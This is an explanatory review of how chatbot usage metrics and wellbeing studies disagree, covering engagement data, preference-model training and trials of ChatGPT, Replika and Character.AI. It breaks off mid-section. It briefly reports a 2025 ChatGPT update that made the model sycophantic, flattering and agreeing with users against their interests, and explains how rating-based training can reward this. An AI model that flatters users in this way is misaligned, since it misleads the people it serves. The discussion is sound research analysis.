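# When usage data and wellbeing studies disagree about AI chatbots

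## What do usage data and wellbeing studies measure?

People use AI chatbots to look things up, write and get advice, and sometimes for company. Usage data and wellbeing studies both offer evidence of how well chatbots serve them. The companies that run chatbots keep usage data, which record what people do with the product. Psychologists and other researchers study wellbeing, or how well a person's life is going, mostly through questionnaires.

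Usage data and wellbeing studies can seem to conflict. ChatGPT reached 1.2 billion active users in 2026 after adding 200 million in two months, according to OpenAI's Adam Fry in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks. Those users became slightly less lonely than a comparison group who gave them up for a single day. Both findings can be accurate because the first counts active users and the second measures loneliness.

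### What firms record

The simplest usage data are counts of minutes spent, messages sent and sessions opened. Together they measure engagement, which is how much and how often people use a product. The return rate is the share of people who opened the chatbot on a given day and came back within a day, a week or a month. A firm gets these numbers for every user at almost no cost, and they record what people did, whereas a survey depends on what people remember doing. But they don't show why people used the chatbot, because an hour of chat looks the same in the data whether the person enjoyed it, needed it for work or couldn't stop.

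Approval ratings measure users' opinions more directly. A user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply, or picks the better of two replies shown side by side. Users give these ratings within seconds and judge only the replies shown. The ratings also leave out everyone who doesn't bother to click. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up; a thumbs-down is easier to explain, since people click it in frustration.

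Firms also want to know what people talk about, but there are too many conversations for staff to read, so they use classifiers, which are models that label each conversation. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written jointly with the MIT Media Lab, describes using classifiers to look for signs of empathy, affection or support in nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. The classifiers returned only the labels and kept none of the text. OpenAI acknowledges that they can miss nuances. Better classifiers still wouldn't show whom the user would otherwise have asked, because a label gives only the subject of a chat. For example, some of the people who gave up AI for Zhao and colleagues' study turned to family members for recipes, but a firm's records would show only that a user had asked for a recipe.

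### How ratings choose versions and train models

Firms use these numbers in A/B tests to decide between versions of a product. The firm gives version A to one randomly chosen group of users and version B to another, then compares what the two groups do. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences, and usage patterns as what the company looks at in such tests. Because users are assigned at random, a difference between the groups comes from the version or from chance, and chance matters less as the groups grow.

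An A/B test is as good an experimental design as any in the wellbeing literature, but one that counts thumbs-up ratings and visits can only show which version gets more of them. A firm could also send both groups a loneliness questionnaire a month later, but OpenAI's list includes nothing like that. And since both groups use the chatbot, an A/B test can't show how either would have done without it.

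Ratings can also shape the model itself. OpenAI says it starts from a model already trained on a large body of text, trains it further on examples of good replies, and then runs reinforcement learning. In that last stage, the model writes several replies to a prompt, a reward signal scores them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI combines many reward signals, covering correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and the weight on each affects how the finished model behaves.

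Nobody can rate every reply during training, so a second model stands in for the raters. This preference model learns from pairs of replies of which a person chose one and rejected the other. It gives each reply a score, and in the textbook version the scores relate to choices like this:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person would choose A, and a one-point lead for A means about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made. The preference model can then supply a reward for replies no person has seen. Thumbs data fit this method less well because, as Lambert points out, each click applies to a single reply with no other to compare it with, but firms can still train on them. OpenAI did so for a ChatGPT update in April 2025, which it withdrew within days because the model had become sycophantic,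 flattering and agreeing with users at the expense of their interests. If raters like something that does them no good over a month, a preference model trained on their ratings will reward it unless another signal counteracts this.

### What wellbeing studies record

Researchers in this field mostly use questionnaires that psychologists developed for other purposes. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that used four questionnaires common in the literature. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at OpenAI.

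| Measure | What it asks about | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (UCLA scale, eight items) | Feeling isolated or cut off from others | 1 to 4 |
| Socialisation (Lubben scale, six items) | Contact with family and friends | 0 to 5 |
| Emotional dependence | Distress at being apart from the chatbot; feeling a need for it | 1 to 5 |
| Problematic use | Compulsive use that harms other parts of life | 1 to 5 |

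The first two measures belong together because a person who socializes often can still feel very lonely. The last two apply only to people who use a chatbot, so researchers can't use them to compare users with non-users. Fang and colleagues took the dependence questions from a scale about attachment to other people and reworded them to refer to a chatbot.

Other questionnaires cover life as a whole. On life satisfaction scales, people rate how far they agree with statements such as "I am satisfied with my life." Thriving scales are broader and include purpose, relationships and a sense of accomplishment. Zhao and colleagues used a thriving scale alongside a UCLA loneliness scale, and added questions on mood and on whether people felt competent and in charge of their own choices. Loneliness fell among the people in their experiment who stopped using AI, but mood and general wellbeing didn't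 measurably change. A headline could therefore cite the same trial to say that AI "harms wellbeing" or "has no effect on wellbeing", depending on which measure it relied on.

### What each study design can show

A one-off survey questions many people at a single moment. Gallup and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and that those who did were lonelier. This is good evidence about how common the practice is and who takes it up, but poor evidence about whether it causes loneliness. The link may come from selection, meaning that people who were already lonely chose to use chatbots more. Gallup's researchers wrote that they couldn't distinguish selection from an effect of the chatbot, or from other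 circumstances that led to both loneliness and chatbot use.

Researchers can learn more about whether loneliness leads to chatbot use, or the reverse, by surveying the same people repeatedly. Suppose loneliness in January predicts chatbot use in March, but use in January doesn't predict any change in loneliness by March. That would suggest that lonelier people turn to chatbots, while the opposite pattern would suggest that use affects loneliness. Neither pattern would be conclusive, because something else may cause both. Someone whose relationship ends in February may become lonelier and start chatting more in the same week, and if the surveys don't ask about the break-up, adding more rounds won't show whether it caused both changes.

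A randomised trial deals with selection by assigning people to groups by chance, so that lonely and sociable people are spread evenly across them. This helps only with comparisons between the assigned groups. Fang and colleagues asked everyone in their trial to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomised the mode (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and the kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), giving nine groups. The trial can therefore show whether voice and text have different effects. It had no group without a chatbot, so if everyone's loneliness changed over the four weeks, something else, such as the holidays, could be responsible. The researchers also didn't assign the number of minutes beyond the daily minimum, so differences between heavy and light users could reflect who chose to use ChatGPT more rather than the effect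 of using it.

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to stop using chatbots. Zhao and colleagues, based at Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon, recruited 625 Americans who had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for 14 days in one group and for one day in the comparison group. The one-day block was meant to make both groups feel they were in the same kind of study and to reduce the difference in their dropout rates.

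Zhao and colleagues argue that trials which introduce people to a chatbot can measure effects only on new users, and that such trials will get harder to run as non-users become scarce. The second point seems right, but the first is a little too strong for the MIT and OpenAI trial, where about half the participants already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week. Deactivation trials have their own problems. Participants know whether they have stopped using the chatbot, and may expect to feel better if they have. They also give up every use at once, from spreadsheet help to late-night chat, so the trial measures only the combined effect of losing all these uses.

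### Reading an effect in standard deviations

Questionnaires have different ranges, so researchers usually convert results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores in a group are. Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell by 0.10 SD. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants began with an average loneliness score of 2.22 and an SD of 0.77, so a fall of that size would be 0.077 of a point per question, or about 0.6 of a point across all eight questions. The average would fall by that much if six in ten people lowered one answer by one step, such as from "often" to "sometimes", and the rest changed nothing.

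The effect is small and hard to notice in any one person. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one from the less lonely group would be less lonely about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. But the average doesn't show how the change is distributed. The effect would also be 0.10 if nine people in ten didn't change and the tenth improved by a full SD, about six steps across the eight answers, which that person would certainly notice. And a small average shift over hundreds of millions of users adds up to a lot of loneliness.

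Zhao and colleagues' loneliness estimate also has a margin of error. Their data are compatible with effects from roughly 0.01 SD to 0.19 SD, or from almost nothing to twice the headline figure. The p-value is 0.028, which means that if stopping had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in a hundred.

### Companion chatbots and assistants

A companion chatbot is one that a firm offers as a friend, partner or character, such as Replika or Character.AI. An assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a general-purpose chatbot for tasks and questions. The distinction reflects how firms design and market their products, but people don't use them strictly along those lines. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, concluded that the distinction isn't meaningful for policy purposes, because the risks come from the underlying technology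 and design features regardless of the label. It still matters when interpreting evidence, because the two kinds of product attract different users and a result from one may not apply to the other.

Assistants such as ChatGPT have far more users than companion apps such as Character.AI. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, over 100 million of them paying, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (DoNews, 2026), which relays Bloomberg's account of an OpenAI briefing. *Character.AI破产启示录* (Yang, 2026) reports that Character.AI has over 20 million monthly users who average 75 minutes a day, but gives no origin for the figures. Only about 139,000 of those users subscribe. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and was losing $8 million a month. Very high engagement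 therefore isn't even a reliable sign that people will pay.

The best current figures on general chatbot use in the United States come from a February 2026 survey, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Of all adults, 42% use chatbots to search for information, 25% for fun, 20% for medical advice, 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among employed adults, 38% use them for tasks at work. About a quarter of adults use a chatbot daily, including 4% who do so almost constantly. Among adults under 30, one in five use chatbots for emotional support or advice, twice the share of all adults. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute found that around a third of respondents had used a chatbot for emotional support within the past year, according to JCOTS.

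Firms' own counts of emotional use are much lower than survey estimates, at a few per cent of conversations or less. Much of that gap arises because surveys count people and firms count conversations. Someone who has forty ChatGPT conversations in a month, one of them about a quarrel with a sister, counts fully in a survey but as one fortieth in a tally of chats. Zhao and colleagues collected both kinds of data from one group of users. Nearly four in five had used AI for social purposes at some point, but relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the conversations collected.

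### Three ways the evidence can part

The simplest reason usage data and wellbeing studies disagree is that they measure different things. A thumbs-up rates a single reply, and a return visit shows that someone chose the chatbot over whatever else they could have done at that moment. A loneliness score reflects a person's relationships, most of which don't involve the chatbot. Someone can like every conversation, with good reason, and still see less of their friends because the conversations took up the evening. Researchers call this displacement, and it would not show up in ratings of individual conversations.

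Usage data and wellbeing studies also cover different periods. Ratings take seconds to collect, and return rates take days or weeks. Friendships weaken over months, but the longest of the experiments above kept people on their assigned routine for only four weeks. If a chatbot comforted someone at first but left them more isolated months later, it would do well in the firm's records and might do well in a short trial too.

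Usage data and wellbeing studies can each represent some users more than others. Suppose nine users chat for five minutes a day and a tenth user chats for three hours. The tenth user accounts for 80% of the minutes but only one in ten answers on a questionnaire. OpenAI found that emotionally expressive use of ChatGPT's voice mode was concentrated in a small group, even among heavy users, and warned that averages across the whole platform may not show what happens to that group. People who quit a chatbot stop generating usage data, and trials lose participants too. The MIT and OpenAI trial enrolled 2,539 people but included only 981 in the final analysis, so its results don't show how the chatbot affected the rest.

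## Do heavy users of companion chatbots fare worse?

People who use companion chatbots mainly for company report lower wellbeing than people who use the same products for other reasons. It is much less clear that the chatbots cause this, because researchers have mostly studied people who chose these products for themselves, and lonely people are more likely to choose them. Researchers who followed users for a year found only small links between chatbot use and how people fared later. The reason for using a chatbot also seems to matter more than the amount of use. Among Character.AI users, heavier users tended to report higher wellbeing.

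### Users who say a companion helped

The best-known favourable evidence is *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika when it ran on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford asked the students about their loneliness, the support they had from other people and what Replika did for them. Thirty students, about 3%, said that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that about 90% of the survey's respondents were lonely, against 53% in comparable student populations, and suggests that companions may be a lifeline for students in acute distress.

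Thirty students' reports that a chatbot stopped them thinking about suicide should be taken seriously, and an average loneliness score could easily miss such an effect. But these are the students' own beliefs about what happened. Suicidal thoughts fluctuate, and Maples and colleagues had no matched group without Replika to show how many students would have felt better anyway. They also questioned only users, so they missed anyone who had tried the app, found it upsetting and left. The 90% figure may simply reflect selection. Companion chatbots have changed a great deal since GPT-3, so the share for current products may be higher or lower than 3%.

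*AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* describes a study in which Marita Skjuve and colleagues followed users of a social chatbot and found that they came to trust it, told it more and felt that it knew them individually. This helps explain why people rate companions well, though feeling known by a chatbot is different from being less lonely overall. A large study of Japanese adults, which comes closer to addressing loneliness overall, found that people who used AI companions reported higher wellbeing and that the link was strongest among the loneliest, according to *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*.

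Smart speakers, which talk but aren't companion chatbots, also provide some evidence. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older adults living alone, in which those who used a speaker often were less lonely two months later. Depression fell among both frequent and occasional users, which makes it harder to credit how much people used the speakers. Talking to a companion chatbot has also eased loneliness in short experiments.

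### How selection can create a gap

Selection can make a harmless chatbot look harmful. Suppose 300 people in a group of 1,000 are lonely, and a new companion chatbot has no effect on anyone's loneliness. Of the lonely people, 150 become heavy users, as do 100 of the other 700. Everyone else uses it lightly.

| | Lonely | Not lonely | Total | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 150 | 100 | 250 | 60% |
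| Light users | 150 | 600 | 750 | 20% |

In a survey of these people, heavy users would be three times as likely to be lonely as everyone else. The whole gap exists because half of the lonely people became heavy users, compared with one in seven of the others. A researcher who knew who had been lonely beforehand could compare the heavy users in that group with the rest of it and see that the chatbot made no difference. A one-off survey lacks that information, and adjusting for age, relationship status or number of friends helps only to the extent that those things indicate earlier loneliness.

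If the researcher returns a year later and nothing else has happened, 60% of the heavy users are still lonely. Nobody has changed, so researchers who track changes won't mistake this gap for harm. But suppose that during the year, 50 of the light users who weren't lonely get divorced or move to a new city, become lonely, and start using the chatbot heavily. Now 200 of 300 heavy users are lonely, or 67%, and everyone whose use went up has become lonelier, even though the chatbot hasn't affected anyone. To rule this out, researchers need to measure the divorces and moves, or decide at random who uses the chatbot.

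Dropout can also distort the results. If, in the original group of 1,000, half of the heavy users who aren't lonely stopped answering surveys, the share of lonely people among the remaining heavy users would rise from 60% to 75%, again without anyone changing. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing each person only with their own earlier answers, unless people leave because of how they have changed. If a chatbot gave some shy users the confidence to make friends, and they then lost interest in online surveys, the study would miss the people the chatbot had helped most. It could just as easily miss people whose lives had got much worse.

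### What Character.AI users reported

In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people chat with characters that they or other users have created. They recruited participants through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated six statements about their life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and sense of belonging, and 237 of them also shared chat histories containing nearly 465,000 messages. American government agencies and the Sloan Foundation funded the study, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026.

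Heavier use was associated with higher wellbeing, with a difference of 0.27 for each standard deviation of intensity. But only two of the seven questions used to score intensity concern behaviour: time per day, and how many chatbots the person felt able to confide in. The other five concern habits and feelings, such as being proud to use chatbots or sorry if they disappeared. Some of the link may therefore exist because cheerful people tend to answer questions more positively. The link also didn't appear among the people who donated their chats, although that group was small.

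By contrast, the 11.8% of Character.AI users who gave companionship as their main reason for using it scored 0.48 lower on wellbeing (margin of error 0.25 to 0.70) than other users of the same age, gender and relationship status who had used it as intensively and for as long. The paper calls its coefficients standardised, but the model's intercept of 4.57 implies that wellbeing stayed on its original seven-point scale, so the gap is about half a point. The link was also negative when the researchers identified companionship from users' descriptions of their chatbots (−0.32) or from the donated chats (−0.27).

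Many of those other users also treated the chatbot as a companion. When the researchers asked everyone to describe their relationship with it, 51% used words like "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Nearly 93% of the people who donated chats had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. The 11.8% may therefore differ mainly because they went to Character.AI looking for company, which seems to reflect their lives more than an effect of the product.

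Heavy companionship users in the survey reported about the same wellbeing as light ones. In the model that tests this, each SD of intensity is associated with 0.30 higher wellbeing for people with other motives. The figure is 0.31 lower for companionship users, which leaves roughly zero. Zhang and colleagues correctly write that the negative link with companionship was stronger among intensive users, but this is easy to misread because it compares companionship users with other users at each level of intensity. The estimate is rough because there were only about 133 companionship users.

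The pattern is clearer for disclosure. Among companionship users, each standard deviation increase in willingness to share personal matters was associated with about 0.30 lower wellbeing, whereas in human friendships, opening up usually goes with feeling better. But 61% of the most revealing conversations involved emotional distress, and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. People in a crisis have more of this to disclose, so the same association would appear even if disclosing to a chatbot did them no harm.

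Having more close friends and relatives was more strongly associated with wellbeing than anything about the chatbot, with each standard deviation of network size corresponding to roughly half a point more wellbeing. When the researchers included network size and left out intensity, the companionship gap fell by about half, to 0.22, with a margin of error that almost reached zero. Leaving out intensity probably explains part of that drop. Still, a result that changes this much with the choice of variables is weak evidence of how companionship affects people.

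Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) claims more than the study's data support. It says that users with limited offline networks felt lonelier after seeking emotional support from chatbots, but the researchers questioned each person only once, so they couldn't observe whether anyone's loneliness changed. They also found no sign that the companionship gap differed between people with large and small offline networks.

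The survey's results for intensity of use are almost the opposite of the university's account. The paper's figures imply that each additional standard deviation of intensity went with about 0.36 more wellbeing among people whose networks were one standard deviation smaller than average, but only 0.14 more among people whose networks were one standard deviation larger. Zhang and colleagues interpret the same result as a sign that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of having friends. The figures fit both interpretations, but they don't show what caused what.

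### Following users for a year

Much of the same team then surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again after an average of 12 months (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Living with AI Companions*). By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots.

People who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to keep using them, which would please a firm looking at its return rate. For each additional standard deviation of initial intensity, the odds that a person was still using a chatbot a year later nearly doubled. Intensive users also went on to use chatbots more for companionship and to disclose more to them. Among the 331 people who kept using chatbots, the number who described theirs in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

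The links with wellbeing were much weaker. The researchers split them into three parts, all in SDs:

| Type of use | Direct link from earlier use to later wellbeing | Indirect link through continued use | Indirect link from later use through less time with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Companionship, from users' descriptions | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Willingness to disclose | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

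The direct link is what remains after the model accounts for a person's wellbeing at the start and chatbot use at the end. None of the direct links differed reliably from zero, but the indirect links did, though only narrowly for the one through continued use. When the researchers instead used people's own ratings of how much they used Character.AI for companionship, the link through continued use was −0.01 and indistinguishable from zero.

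Each indirect link is the product of two others. One SD more intensity at the start went with 0.42 SD more intensity a year later, and each SD of that later intensity went with 0.08 SD less wellbeing. This gives an indirect link of about −0.03 (0.42 × −0.08). For displacement, one SD more intensity at the second survey went with 0.17 SD less time with other people in person, and each SD of in-person time went with 0.14 SD more wellbeing. This gives an indirect link of about −0.02 (−0.17 × 0.14). Wellbeing at the start predicted later wellbeing far better than chatbot use did, with each SD going with about 0.75 SD more wellbeing a year later.

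The timing is a bigger weakness than the size. The displacement calculation uses chatbot use, in-person time and wellbeing from the second survey only. The researchers didn't ask about in-person time in the first survey, so they can't tell whether anyone's had fallen. People who lost touch with friends for some other reason, then chatted more and felt worse, would produce the same result. The year between surveys therefore does less to establish displacement than it might seem. The deactivation experiment is better evidence of displacement, because Zhao and colleagues chose at random who gave up AI for longer, and those people then socialised more.

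Zhang and colleagues checked whether the timing mattered by simulating how much people might have used chatbots between the two surveys. The link between chatbot use and wellbeing stayed negative but weakened as the simulated figures moved closer to what people had reported at the start. That pattern is equally consistent with recent use affecting wellbeing and with a bad few months leading people both to feel worse and to chat more.

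The study also lost 63% of its original sample, mostly because the researchers couldn't contact the nearly 60% of participants who were no longer active on Prolific. Each SD of intensity at the start lowered the odds of returning by about 37%, and each SD of wellbeing by about 27%. The study therefore lost heavy users, whose outcomes mattered most to its question, at a higher rate than light users.

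The loss of happier people also distorts simple comparisons. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among everyone in the first survey and 4.41 among those who answered the second, but at least some of that drop comes from who returned. To correct for this, the researchers used known characteristics to estimate each person's chance of returning, and included a term based on that estimate in their models. This method, known as a Heckman correction, can adjust for age or starting wellbeing, but it can't be relied on to account for what happened to people during the year they dropped out.

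### Loneliness and chatbot use in turn

Two surveys a year apart are too few to show which change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) used four surveys, spaced four months apart. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), the 2,149 participants were adults from Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, with an average age of 40. In each survey, 26% to 30% had used a chatbot socially in the previous four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company, so most of these users were probably not heavy users of companion apps.

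People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes by the next. People whose social use rose also tended to feel more isolated four months later. Folk told 404 Media (*Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*) that both effects were small and about the same size. He cautioned against calling the pattern a "spiral", because other changes in people's lives could increase both chatbot use and loneliness.

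This is stronger evidence of harm than anything in the Stanford work, because the change in chatbot use came before the change in isolation. Folk and Dunn also asked about some events that could create a false link, including break-ups, house moves, new relationships and becoming a parent. None of these predicted more chatbot use, although a break-up was followed by weaker feelings of social connection. That makes a divorce less likely to explain both changes, but something they didn't ask about, such as an illness or a falling-out with a friend during the four months, still could.

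The result depends on how the researchers measured loneliness. Chatbot use predicted later loneliness when they asked a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't predict any loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes the difference to social connection being a stable part of how people see themselves, while feelings of isolation shift more easily. That is plausible, but a broader measure should also be less vulnerable to the quirks of one question. If chatbots were displacing friendships on a large scale, one would expect some sign of it on the broader measure.

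Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. They also lost many participants. Only 979 people answered all four surveys, though another 466 answered three. Together with the Stanford follow-up, their findings suggest that lonely people turn to chatbots and that the chatbots may make some of them a little lonelier. The evidence for the first claim is stronger because it held on both of Folk and Dunn's measures.

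### Different users, different outcomes

In September 2026, researchers in Singapore argued in *Nature Human Behaviour* that the useful question is who benefits from companion chatbots and who bears the risks. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), they worry that people with plenty of friends will use a companion for practice, while isolated people will use it as a replacement and so bear most of the harm.

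The evidence on who gains and who loses doesn't yet support this pattern. Isolated people seem more drawn to companionship. In the Stanford survey, an average of about 12% used Character.AI mainly for company, and the share was about three percentage points higher among people whose networks were one standard deviation smaller. But companionship use was linked to lower wellbeing about equally among people with many close ties and people with few. In the Japanese study, companion use had the strongest positive link with wellbeing among the loneliest people. The Singapore researchers could still be right about the most isolated users, since an online panel is unlikely to include many of them.

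*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined a quasi-experiment using social media data with interviews of 18 people who used Replika, Character.AI and similar products. In a quasi-experiment, researchers look for a fair comparison group in existing data instead of assigning people at random. Matching people by what they post online can remove some selection bias, but only to the extent that they post about whatever led them to a companion. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes the effects as highly dependent on context.

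Liu and colleagues sorted users of companion chatbots into seven types, including "Fulfilled Dependent", "Lonely Light" and "Socially Challenged Frequent". *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) lists them in its review of earlier work. As these labels suggest, some dependent users are content and some light users are lonely. But Liu and colleagues used loneliness to form the groups, so the types can't show that a chatbot made one group lonely and left another fulfilled.

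Heavy use isn't necessarily addiction either. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which found that the evidence isn't enough to show either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction to chatbots and robots. The reviewers instead describe a wide spectrum of involvement.

Sahandi and Banks were more careful than Liu and colleagues to keep user types separate from the outcome. They analysed data on 467 people who talked to AI socially, three-quarters of them with general-purpose models such as ChatGPT. They sorted these people by their relationship with the AI, without using loneliness, and found five groups that ranged from treating it as a tool to feeling intimately bonded with it. People in the closer groups felt much more cared for and connected in that relationship, but their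 general loneliness differed only slightly from that of people who treated the AI as a tool.

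## What happens when people are assigned to use a chatbot?

People feel less lonely right after a short chat with a companion chatbot, but most trials lasting two weeks or more have found neither lower loneliness overall nor clear harm. Random assignment removes the selection problem in the Character.AI surveys, but a trial's result still depends on what the researchers compared the chatbot with, which in these trials ranged from sitting in silence to texting a fellow student.

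### Fifteen minutes with a companion

The best-known evidence that companions ease loneliness is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), a set of studies that Harvard Business School partly funded. The researchers built their own companion, "Jessie", on OpenAI's models. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes chatting with Jessie, chatting with another participant, using YouTube or doing nothing. They rated how lonely they felt at that moment on a 100-point scale, both before and after.

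| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot did about as well as a person, but that person was a stranger the participant would probably never meet again. Sitting alone with nothing to do made people lonelier, so doing better than that was easy. The fall in loneliness after watching YouTube narrowly missed statistical significance, and 37 people are too few to conclude that YouTube doesn't help. The researchers also excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, most of them for getting one confusing question wrong, although the results held when they included them.

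In a later, fairer comparison, De Freitas and colleagues gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots that ran on the same model, GPT-4, with different instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and by 2.1 with an assistant that kept to formal, unemotional help. It didn't fall with a chatbot that would only do grammar, arithmetic and unit conversions. That chatbot may have annoyed participants by turning down most of what they might want to talk about, so the gap of 6.6 points (0.38 SD) between the companion and the assistant is the more useful result.

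People also felt much more "heard" by the companion, rating it 71 out of 100 compared with 25 for the assistant. The researchers conclude that feeling heard explains most of the reduction in loneliness. That may be right, but they randomised only which chatbot people used, not whether people felt heard. People who became less lonely for some other reason might also have rated the companion as a better listener.

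Asking people about loneliness before and after a chat could also prompt them to report an improvement. To test this, another 713 people reported their loneliness only afterwards. Companion users averaged 25.6 for loneliness, compared with 36.9 for people who had the limited chatbot. The effect therefore doesn't depend on asking twice, though people still answered within minutes of the chat.

The most informative of these experiments lasted a week. One group chatted with Jessie for 15 minutes a day, while a control group only answered the loneliness questions. The chatbot group's loneliness scores averaged 36.6 before each chat and 30.7 after it. The control group's average works out to about 36, so the chatbot users began each session roughly as lonely as people without a chatbot. Loneliness fell gradually over the week in both groups, and no faster among the chatbot users. De Freitas's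 later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, accordingly describes the relief as acute and not cumulative across sessions.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In the largest of the longer trials, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 people used GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, for 28 days. OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), describes the trial alongside an analysis of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Each of the trial's nine conditions had about 109 people and combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a kind of conversation.

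In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues stressed differences between the conditions. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and emotional dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among people who used it a lot. The models behind these comparisons adjusted for how long each person spent chatting, which undid part of the randomisation because the assigned mode itself affected how long people chatted. Someone who spent six minutes a day on the text version was keener than most text users, while six minutes was about average for the engaging voice. Comparing text and voice users who spent equal time therefore means comparing keen people with typical ones, and they may differ in loneliness for that reason alone.

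In the revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues no longer report those differences. They detected no significant effect of the conditions on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use, even though the conversations differed. They emphasise instead that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes on all four measures, whichever condition they were in.

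This second finding is a correlation within a randomised trial, because people chose how long to chat beyond the daily minimum of five minutes. Adjusting for how lonely they were at the start doesn't rule out that a bad month could have made some people both chat more and feel lonelier. Fortune (2025) nonetheless opened its report on the first version by suggesting that ChatGPT might be making its most loyal users lonelier.

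The randomised part of the trial offers a weak test of whether extra minutes cause harm. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. If time with ChatGPT made people lonelier, those given the engaging voice should have ended up worse off than those given text. The researchers detected no such difference, but the extra time came to about 50 minutes over four weeks, so any harm may have been too small to detect. The engaging voice could also have had a benefit that offset the harm. A proper test would randomly assign some people to five minutes a day and others to, say, half an hour.

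The same figures show how usage data and wellbeing measures can disagree within a single experiment. If OpenAI had run this as an A/B test and picked the version with the most minutes, the engaging voice would have beaten text by 42%, but the wellbeing results gave no reason to prefer it. Some of the extra time may be due to listening taking longer than reading, so it may not mean that people liked the voice more. The average text user didn't reach the five minutes the researchers had asked for.

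Across all conditions, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and also socialised slightly less. There was no comparison group without a chatbot, so nobody can tell whether ChatGPT caused either change.

### A companion against word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a comparison group that didn't use a chatbot, which the MIT and OpenAI trial lacked. The researchers randomly assigned 183 Americans to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing *New York Times* word games such as Wordle. Both tasks involved typing alone, and both groups received the same pay. The researchers used screenshots to check that participants did the task, which they did on an average of 6.6 days a week. The final analysis covered the 155 people who finished. Princeton and the US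 National Science Foundation funded the research.

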